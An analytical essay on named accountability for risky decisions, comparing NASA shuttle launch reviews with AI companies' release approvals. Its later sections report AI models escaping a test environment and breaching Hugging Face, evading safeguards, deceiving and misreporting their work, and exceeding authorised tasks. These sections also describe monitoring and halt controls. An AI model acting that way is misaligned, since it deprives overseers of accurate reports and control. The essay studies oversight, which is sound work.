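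NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003. Foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and hit a wing, and managers had decided during the flight that the strike was not dangerous, despite their engineers' concerns. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Each time, NASA went through its readiness process and declared it safe to keep flying. The Board thought each decision had seemed correct on its own.

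Two accidents 17 years apart with similar histories are good evidence that the organisation was part of the cause. But Vaughan's book and the Board's comparison of the accidents are not independent sources. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the chapter containing the comparison.

Vaughan's account explains the years of waivers better than it explains the night before Challenger's launch. Boisjoly had not grown used to the damage. Six months earlier, he had warned in a memo of a catastrophe and loss of life if no one fixed the O-rings, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected in 1999 that Vaughan had blamed culture when the real cause was power, and that managers overruled the engineers because they could. The Board also wrote that individuals "always must assume responsibility for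 their actions". Years of accepting the damage made it easier for Thiokol's four managers to recommend the launch, but they had just heard their own engineers argue against it.

### From the organisation to one person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argued that a human operator who had little control can take the blame for an accident. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

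One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot had disconnected. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, who did make serious mistakes. Elish pointed out that automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

An AI company could put a safety manager in the same position by having them sign for a release whose date and budget someone else set. Elish's description doesn't fit a chief executive well, because a chief executive controls both the date and the budget. Her argument is therefore a better reason to choose the signer carefully than to have no signer.

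The political scientist Christopher Hood gave reasons to expect organisations to choose badly. *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how officials protect themselves by managing the public story, by arranging for someone else to hold formal responsibility, and by following routines that will be easy to defend. A leader who has a delegate sign may be protecting themselves this way, even without intending to. But Hood also argued that blame can help to establish who is responsible.

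At a House hearing in June 1986, Congressman Manuel Lujan wondered whether NASA had shifted the blame to Kilminster. He suggested that the agency had asked for the signed telefax so that, if anyone questioned the launch, it could prove Kilminster had approved it. Kilminster said he hadn't seen it that way and that the request hadn't really surprised him, though he found the whole episode unusual.

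The Columbia Board noted that NASA's readiness reviews still worked by consensus, with every responsible party signing, and concluded that this in effect left no one accountable. So a signature gives people an obvious person to blame only where few people sign, as at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether blame ends the inquiry

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that many investigations find the part that broke and the person closest to the failure. The organisation then fixes the part, replaces or retrains the person, and believes it has solved the problem. After Challenger, NASA appointed new directors at Johnson, Marshall and Kennedy. By 2003, the schedule pressure and the lack of concern about unexpected hardware behaviour had both returned.

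This history supports the Board's view that changing the people is not enough, but it doesn't show that blaming them stopped anyone from looking for other causes. The Presidential Commission had also recommended changes to NASA's structure and safety organisation. NASA made many of them, but its managers later undid them under pressure to cut costs, so reorganising NASA did not solve the problem permanently either.

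The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) records hearings that began four days after the Commission published its report. Robert Roe, who chaired them, said that Congress had been too shy about finding fault with NASA, and Lujan said the committee might have been too trusting. In October, when everyone involved had known for months who signed the telefax, the committee concluded that the fundamental problem was several years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors.

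Seven people died on live television, which guaranteed that kind of attention. A company that reviews a near miss in private could much more easily discipline one manager and end the review there, so the critics' warning is more convincing for small incidents than for famous ones.

### Blame and the reporting of problems

Sidney Dekker, a researcher on accidents and human error, explained in *Just Culture* (2007) why fear of blame can spread even when an organisation promises to punish only reckless conduct. Somebody has to decide which mistakes were reckless, usually after learning how badly things turned out. Staff can't be sure how that person will judge them, so it is safest to keep quiet. Dekker wanted people to account for what they had done, but in a way that helps those who were hurt and teaches the organisation something.

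Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment and exposure in the press. A new law that year protected most of them from both and made it an offence not to report. Controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year under the new system, up from 15 in the year before the law. The people who ran the system knew who had filed the reports but had to keep their identities confidential.

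A rise of that size strongly suggests that controllers had previously left incidents unreported. But the law changed several things at once, so some of the increase may have come from the new duty to report. More reports also don't prove that flying became safer.

Amy Edmondson found a similar pattern in American hospitals in 1996. She compared eight nursing teams and expected the better-run ones to make fewer mistakes with drugs, but their recorded error rates were higher, apparently because their nurses were more willing to discuss mistakes. Eight teams is a small sample, and she didn't assign leaders to them at random, but the result is a reason not to judge a team by how few errors it reports.

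Some doctors think hospitals have taken this reasoning too far. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that clinicians who know a reasonable safety rule, such as washing their hands, but repeatedly ignore it should face penalties. Their proposal would not penalize honest mistakes.

The controllers and nurses were reporting their own mistakes, whereas an executive signs for work that other people did. Engineers further down may find it easier to speak up if the executive takes the blame, or harder if the executive starts to treat every awkward report as a personal threat. The studies don't show which effect is larger.

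### Who paid for the Challenger decision

If the signature had settled who was blamed, Kilminster, who signed, should have suffered most. The Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch* reported in March 1986 that he alone kept the same responsibilities among the four vice presidents who had approved the launch. By mid-June he had lost the booster programme but was still a vice president. UPI (1986) reported in May that NASA's managers had also changed jobs.

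| Person | Part in the decision | What had happened by the summer of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Kilminster | Signed the telefax | Kept his duties in March, then lost the booster programme |
| Mason | Led the caucus | Lost authority over the booster engineers |
| Lund | Changed his recommendation | Lost authority over the booster engineers |
| Wiggins | Agreed to the launch | Became deputy to the man who replaced him |
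| Mulloy | Challenged the engineers' data | Became an assistant to a director at Marshall |
| Reinartz | Decided not to tell Aldrich | Asked to leave his post and returned to his old one |
| Hardy | Criticised Thiokol's advice | Retired early |
| McDonald | Refused to sign | Lost his staff, then led the redesign of the joint |
| Boisjoly | Argued against the launch | Lost his direct dealings with NASA, then went on sick leave |

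McDonald and Boisjoly told the Commission on 2 May what had happened to them after they testified. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs* quotes McDonald's complaint that Thiokol "took my people away" and gave him a more menial job. The same newspaper's *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers* says the company also kept both men from examining information about the accident. Rogers called the suggestion of retaliation shocking and told Kilminster, who was answering for the company, that the two engineers should be promoted.

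Ed Garrison, who ran Thiokol's aerospace group, insisted that the company had changed many duties but demoted no one. The Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* reports that he also met Senators Slade Gorton and Donald Riegle, who still had reservations afterwards. In June the company's chairman, Charles Locke, gave the House committee a fuller explanation. He said that McDonald had spoken candidly but harshly about NASA, and that the company wanted to avoid friction with the agency. Locke denied any intention to punish the two men but admitted that Thiokol had not thought enough about how the moves would look.

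Congress put pressure on the company. The Congressional Record's *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986) lists a House resolution from May, sponsored by Edward Markey of Massachusetts, that would have temporarily barred Thiokol from NASA contracts over its treatment of the whistleblowers. KPBS (2021) reports that the company then relented, made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints, which worked when the shuttle returned to flight in 1988. He stayed at Thiokol until 2001.

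Boisjoly didn't recover in the same way. He went on sick leave in July 1986 and never returned to his old work. He also sued Thiokol, claiming among other things that it had falsely certified the motors as safe. A federal court in Utah dismissed the case in 1988 because it treated the certification as an engineering judgement, which the law could not classify as a true or false statement of fact. Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees without accepting legal liability for the accident.

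Of all these men, Boisjoly probably suffered the most, and McDonald might have fared nearly as badly if Congress had not taken an interest. Neither had signed the telefax. By Locke's own account, the company moved McDonald because of what he had said about an important customer. Kilminster's signature helped the Commission and Congress decide whom to question, but it was a poor predictor of who would lose his job.

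The treatment of the engineers supports the critics better than the treatment of Kilminster does. Multinational Monitor (1987), a magazine that campaigned on corporate conduct, wrote that other employees had learned from the engineers' treatment that they were not free to dissent. The magazine had no figures showing that people reported less afterwards, but a Thiokol engineer might understandably have drawn that lesson.

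### Altman's acceptance of responsibility

In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Sam Altman who had decided on the moral rules that ChatGPT follows. Altman didn't want to identify the staff and said that he was the person to hold accountable, since he or the board could overrule those decisions. An answer like this protects employees from public anger, which may help them speak freely inside the company, but outsiders then can't question the people who know the most.

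Altman has since accepted responsibility in public more than once. In April 2026 he apologized by letter to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI had failed to alert the local authorities about a person who allegedly killed eight people there (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). ThePrint's *Sam Altman takes responsibility for OpenAI struggles* (2026) reports that in July he called the company's disappointing year "mostly my fault". He was talking about business and promised better products in the same post, so this admission did him little harm.

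An Australian inquiry tested how far Altman's acceptance of responsibility went. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reached non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary committee. OpenAI instead sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened his appearance on 6 October with an apology.

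Kwon, an OpenAI executive, told the committee that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. When members asked why the company hadn't gone straight to ministers, Kwon said that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He agreed that this was a mistake. But "people" could mean almost anyone at OpenAI, and Kwon apologised for the delay without identifying who had decided to wait.

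OpenAI had already changed its practice. Kwon said it now notified affected organisations at once, even if it didn't yet understand what had happened. The week before the hearing, it had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Public criticism may have encouraged the change, which would count against the claim that blame makes people report less. Kwon, however, attributed it to real-time monitoring of models during training, which let OpenAI spot a breach sooner.

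He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. A government in that position depends heavily on companies reporting their own failures, and they could become less willing to do so if the first company to come forward were treated most harshly. By the time of the hearing, Australia had set up a taskforce on the breaches and was considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

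### What an explanation is worth

Supporters of named sign-off can reply that if nobody's name is attached to a decision, nobody has to explain it. An explanation is useful even if it comes too late to prevent the accident. Under questioning, Lund described the reversed burden of proof. According to UPI, Mason admitted to the Commission that Thiokol had technically broken NASA's rules by relying on the back-up seal. Questioning individuals therefore revealed a good deal about the organisation, which is the kind of knowledge that critics fear blame will suppress.

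But the Commission also learned a great deal from McDonald and Boisjoly, who hadn't signed. Lund hadn't signed the telefax either, and the Commission questioned him because other witnesses described his part in the decision. A signature gives an inquiry a convenient place to start, but a presidential commission investigating seven deaths would have found the people involved without one.

A name is more useful to outsiders with less power, although it doesn't guarantee them an answer. On 9 September 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman personally about the agents' attempts to evade OpenAI's safeguards, and about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. Congressman Greg Casar had also asked OpenAI about the July incidents. He called its reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs he wanted, but he wrote that the reply had revealed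 significant security errors, including a failure to isolate the models properly.

A company can also explain a technical failure without naming anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and exploited weaknesses in shared systems. Engineers elsewhere can learn from that account without knowing who approved the tests. A choice, such as the decision to wait before telling Australia, is much harder to explain without hearing from someone who made it.

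Australia was considering a rule that would require AI companies to report such breaches, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome one. Denmark's experience suggests that the rule should punish a company that hides a breach more severely than one that reports it promptly. The rule could also require each report to name the person who decided when to send it. A committee could then ask that person for their reasons before deciding whether anyone was at fault.

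## Whether the person who signs is able to refuse

An executive who has to explain an approval might say they had no real choice. If that is true, the approval gave no information about the model's safety, because the executive would have signed for a dangerous model too.

Suppose 10 of every 100 releases are unsafe, and an approver who is free to refuse rejects 8 of them, along with 10 of the 90 safe ones. Of the 82 releases that go ahead, 2 are unsafe, or about 2.4 per cent. If pressure halves both kinds of refusal, 6 of the 91 approved releases are unsafe, or about 6.6 per cent. An approver who signs everything leaves the figure at 10 per cent, the same as with no approver, yet the signatures look the same in all three cases.

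An approver's freedom to refuse depends mainly on whether they are also responsible for the schedule or revenue, whether their refusal stops anything, and whether anyone asks them early enough. At Kennedy in 1986, McDonald refused to sign Thiokol's telefax, but Kilminster signed it instead, and the document didn't mention the refusal. Twenty years later, two NASA officials wrote their refusals on the readiness certificate.

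### Two refusals on a readiness certificate

Their flight was STS-121, the shuttle Discovery's mission to the International Space Station in July 2006. Foam from the fuel tank had destroyed Columbia in 2003, and on the next shuttle flight, in 2005, a one-pound piece broke off a different part of the tank. After NASA removed the structures that had shed that piece, its engineers worried most about the 37 "ice-frost ramps", lumps of foam that keep ice from forming on metal brackets along the tank. A new ramp design did worse than the old one in the wind tunnel, so in spring 2006 Administrator Michael Griffin and other senior managers decided to keep the old design for a few more flights.

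Harwood (2006) reports in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that the engineers were worried about pieces breaking off these ramps. The largest piece known to have come off weighed 0.09 pounds, but computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, enough to cause catastrophic damage if one hit the wrong place at the wrong moment. The engineers rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning they would expect such damage at some point in about 100 flights. NASA planned only about 17 more flights, but the rating made this the first shuttle flight with a system formally in the "unacceptable risk" category.

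The Flight Readiness Review for STS-121 lasted two days and filled a room for about 250 people. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran space operations, polled the review board, and everyone was "go" except the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, according to NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), a transcript of the 17 June press conference.

Scolese and O'Connor both crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on the certificate. Harwood (2006), in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*, quotes what they wrote by hand instead. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", but would not appeal because the crew could shelter in the space station. O'Connor was also "no go" because of the ramps, but wrote that he would not appeal Griffin's acceptance of the risk and that he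 concurred with proceeding.

O'Connor admitted that this looked contradictory. He thought foam could make a hole near the landing gear doors that astronauts couldn't repair well enough for a safe return. NASA would then lose the shuttle, but the crew could wait on the station for rescue. He put the danger to the vehicle "just barely" in the unacceptable range and considered the danger to the crew acceptable. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that he voted "no go" partly because he wanted the decision to go to someone senior enough to accept the risk. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said that NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight, but that they believed the crew could return safely.

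### Griffin's reasons

Griffin disagreed with the "probable" rating. He said the shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and neither of its two losses was due to them. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a risk high enough to be called "probable" could easily have produced it. If foam from the ramps had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the chance of at least one such loss in 100 flights would be about 63 per cent, which fits the word "probable", but the chance of none in 114 flights would still be about 32 per cent. Griffin's better argument was that the models predicted a worse problem than flights had shown, though he also took this as a warning that NASA didn't understand the foam well enough.

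He relied more on the astronauts' options after a foam strike. The damage would threaten the shuttle's return, not its climb to orbit, so they would have time to attempt a repair or wait on the station. The station could support them for about 82 days, and NASA expected it could launch Atlantis within seven weeks of a call for help. Russian Soyuz capsules were another option.

A weakness of the rescue plan was that Atlantis would fly with the same ramps. O'Connor agreed that if foam crippled Discovery, launching Atlantis would be a hard decision.

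Griffin also had to consider the schedule, because the shuttle was due to retire in 2010 and the station was still unfinished. He feared that waiting would force NASA to rush several flights in the last year. He openly accepted the risk to the programme and said he would try to shut the programme down if NASA lost another shuttle.

Griffin pointed out that O'Connor and Scolese were "not paid to worry about schedule risk 4 years in the future". This division of work was sensible, because the two headquarters officials could judge the foam without being responsible for finishing the station, while Griffin weighed their judgement against everything else. But it also meant that neither of them could stop the flight. "All of that is advice", Griffin said of what they told him. He argued that NASA wouldn't need an administrator if a launch needed everyone's agreement.

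### What the refusals achieved

Discovery launched on 4 July, after bad weather had stopped two attempts, and landed safely on 17 July. The refusals did not change the launch plan or the ramps. They probably came too late to change the ramp design, because managers had chosen that spring to keep the old ramps and by June had no better ones to install. But the review was two weeks before the launch, so Griffin still had plenty of time to cancel the flight.

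The refusals did make Griffin answer for the decision in public. Reporters asked him several times on the afternoon of the review why he was overruling his own safety chief, and he gave reasons that anyone could check before the launch. Jesse Moore never had to defend flying with cold O-rings because he hadn't heard the objections to it. O'Connor and Scolese were only partly responsible for the difference. The programme manager, Wayne Hale, had already placed the ramps at the top of the risk chart so that senior management would have to decide, and Griffin had sat through the review himself.

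The handwritten notes also recorded that both men opposed risking the vehicle but accepted the risk to the crew, which a bare "go" or "no-go" would not have shown. Their refusals make the other signatures on the certificate more believable, because they show that a senior person could cross out the sentence and keep arguing. Mike Leinbach, the launch director, had attended these reviews since the early 1990s and called this one the best for people speaking their minds. Hale remembered earlier reviews after which people complained in the hallway that they didn't see why it was okay to fly. Leinbach and Hale were praising their own agency, so their remarks are weaker evidence of the freedom to refuse than the crossed-out words are.

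The dissent extended beyond the two refusals. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres had also called the risk unacceptable. Gerstenmaier said the engineers were divided and that it would be wrong to describe the argument as engineers against managers.

O'Connor and Scolese may have risked little by refusing. Someone who writes "no-go" and then declines to appeal is protected from blame if the shuttle is lost, and suffers little if it returns safely. But they also put their names to a public statement and answered reporters' questions, which is more exposure than most people would choose if they only wanted to avoid blame.

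The safe landing doesn't settle who was right. Suppose someone thought before the launch that the chance of losing the shuttle to this foam was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The chance of a safe return was then either 99 or 99.9 per cent, so the landing should lower their confidence in the 1-in-100 estimate only from 50 per cent to about 49.8. NASA hoped to measure how much foam came off using new cameras, and those measurements could reveal more than the landing did. Even with perfect measurements, Griffin would still have had to judge how much danger to a shuttle was worth accepting to finish the station on time.

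### A chief executive who also answers for revenue

The head of an AI company is in a position like Griffin's, but also has a commercial interest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock-market listing until the next year, while Anthropic's listing was days away. A chief executive in that situation can refuse a release but has more reason than almost anyone else in the company to want it.

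The chief executive can still be the right person to decide, because somebody has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, as Griffin weighed the risk from foam against the needs of the space station. But the arrangement is weaker than NASA's if the chief executive doesn't have to address a separate answer from someone without a commercial goal.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has more power than O'Connor had, because the chief executive can't approve a Risk Report without the RSO. Independence is the harder condition to meet. The first two RSOs were founders of the company, and founders usually own a large share of their company. They may care more about its original purpose than a hired manager would, but they also have a stake in its success. If the chief executive can replace the RSO or set their pay, the RSO's approval is an even weaker check. Anthropic could offset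 this by giving the board control over the appointment and by publishing any refusal, at least in outline.

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, says that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. In that respect, the committee has more power than O'Connor had, because Griffin could overrule his "no-go."

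The committee's independence is open to question. *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, an unofficial copy of a 2024 Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev, points out that the committee's members also sit on the full board, which has to consider the company's finances. Sam Altman had left the committee by then. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests, and its members can delay a release only if those briefings, or someone else, give them a reason to.

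So the RSO and the committee each offset some of the pressure on a chief executive, mostly by adding someone else who can refuse. They do less to ensure that this person has nothing to gain from approval.

### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

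*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal interview with Jain, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. The model also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. A Greek account of the same interview, Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

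According to Jain, OpenAI wants a model to keep working when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, but a persistent model may also do things nobody authorised.

The decision disrupted OpenAI's plans for an October release, and the company announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. A company that can turn down a release at such a moment is more believable when it approves one. This is the best public evidence that a release can be refused at OpenAI, though the company was also under heavy scrutiny that month, and releasing a model with these faults could have hurt it more than waiting.

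The public record doesn't identify who made the decision. Jain explained it but may not have made it. CBS News and Reporter.gr both attribute the choice to the company. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, traces it to concerns "voiced by its researchers", so the objection probably started with staff. Under OpenAI's rules, the final decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

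It matters whether the advisers or Altman decided the outcome. If the advisers said "no" and Altman agreed, their advice can hold back a valuable product. If Altman would have waited anyway, perhaps because of the scrutiny, the episode shows little about what happens when he wants to go ahead and they don't. A certificate like Discovery's would have recorded each answer separately.

It is also unclear how far below the standard the model fell. Anyone with a wind gauge could check the wind against NASA's crosswind limit, but OpenAI's public statements give no numerical limit for deception or unauthorised actions, so it is hard to tell whether the company held the next model to the same standard.

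That next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary, which says the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, or how closely a model does what people want, but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Poor reporting of its work was one of the two faults that had held back GPT-6.1. The newer model may still have been a large improvement on the one OpenAI shelved, and the company deserves some credit for publishing the result. But somebody judged this much omission acceptable, and outsiders don't know who it was or what limit they set.

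### A model can act before anyone approves its release

A shuttle can hurt people while it is still on the pad, but the launch poll is about the danger that begins when the boosters ignite. Before ignition, officials can stop the launch and accept a delay. Afterwards, nobody can bring the vehicle back to the pad, so NASA has good reason to make its most formal decision just before ignition.

Approving an AI release is in one sense less final than approving a launch. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it later, though it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. It can also release a model in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, which went to a limited set of organisations before the general public. But a model can act while engineers are still training or testing it, before anyone has approved a release.

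The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test, so even a fully independent approver with a complete veto couldn't have prevented the breach by refusing to release them.

OpenAI later wrote that its safeguards for released products would have prevented the breach. This claim rests on tests the company ran afterward, but if it is correct, the models were more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been after release. Testers may have good reason to leave safeguards off, since they want to know what a model can do. They then need protections suited to the test, which a release approval doesn't normally cover.

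Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes during testing. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

After the breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so at a rate of 48 per cent, compared with zero for GPT-6 Astra. But the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorisation. Each new version therefore needs a new decision, and some of those decisions must be made before the version is finished.

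### Reviews at each stage

Developers recognised part of this problem early. OpenAI's 2023 framework set one risk limit for releasing a model and a higher one for continuing to develop it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as development. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each safety case to "a given context", so a good case for the public version of a model doesn't show that it is safe to test the model with its safeguards switched off.

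In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI halts the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert from its monitoring system is false. The burden of proof therefore falls on the people who want to continue, as Thiokol's engineers had expected it to in 1986.

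| Stage | What can go wrong | Who or what can refuse at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model with access to tools acts outside its limits | Monitoring, which leads to a halt unless staff clear the alert |
| Testing | A model escapes while its usual safeguards are off | Control Room, which blocks an agent's task without an approved safety case |
| Use by staff | A model misuses the access that employees give it | The safety review before internal use |
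| Public release | Outsiders misuse the model, or it exceeds what users authorised | The chief executive or a delegate, and the board committee by delaying |

Holding reviews earlier meets the timing condition but makes it harder to find independent reviewers, because the people who understand a training run well enough to question it are often the people whose project would stop. An automatic halt helps because nobody has to find the courage to start it. However, someone must still decide when to resume, and they will face schedule pressure again when they do.

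OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had more safeguards. Bloomberg reported that it had resumed by mid-November, after cutting the models off from the internet. Engineers can check whether a model is cut off from the internet, but whether OpenAI is "confident" depends on whose confidence counts. A signed decision to resume could name that person and state what would make them stop the training again.
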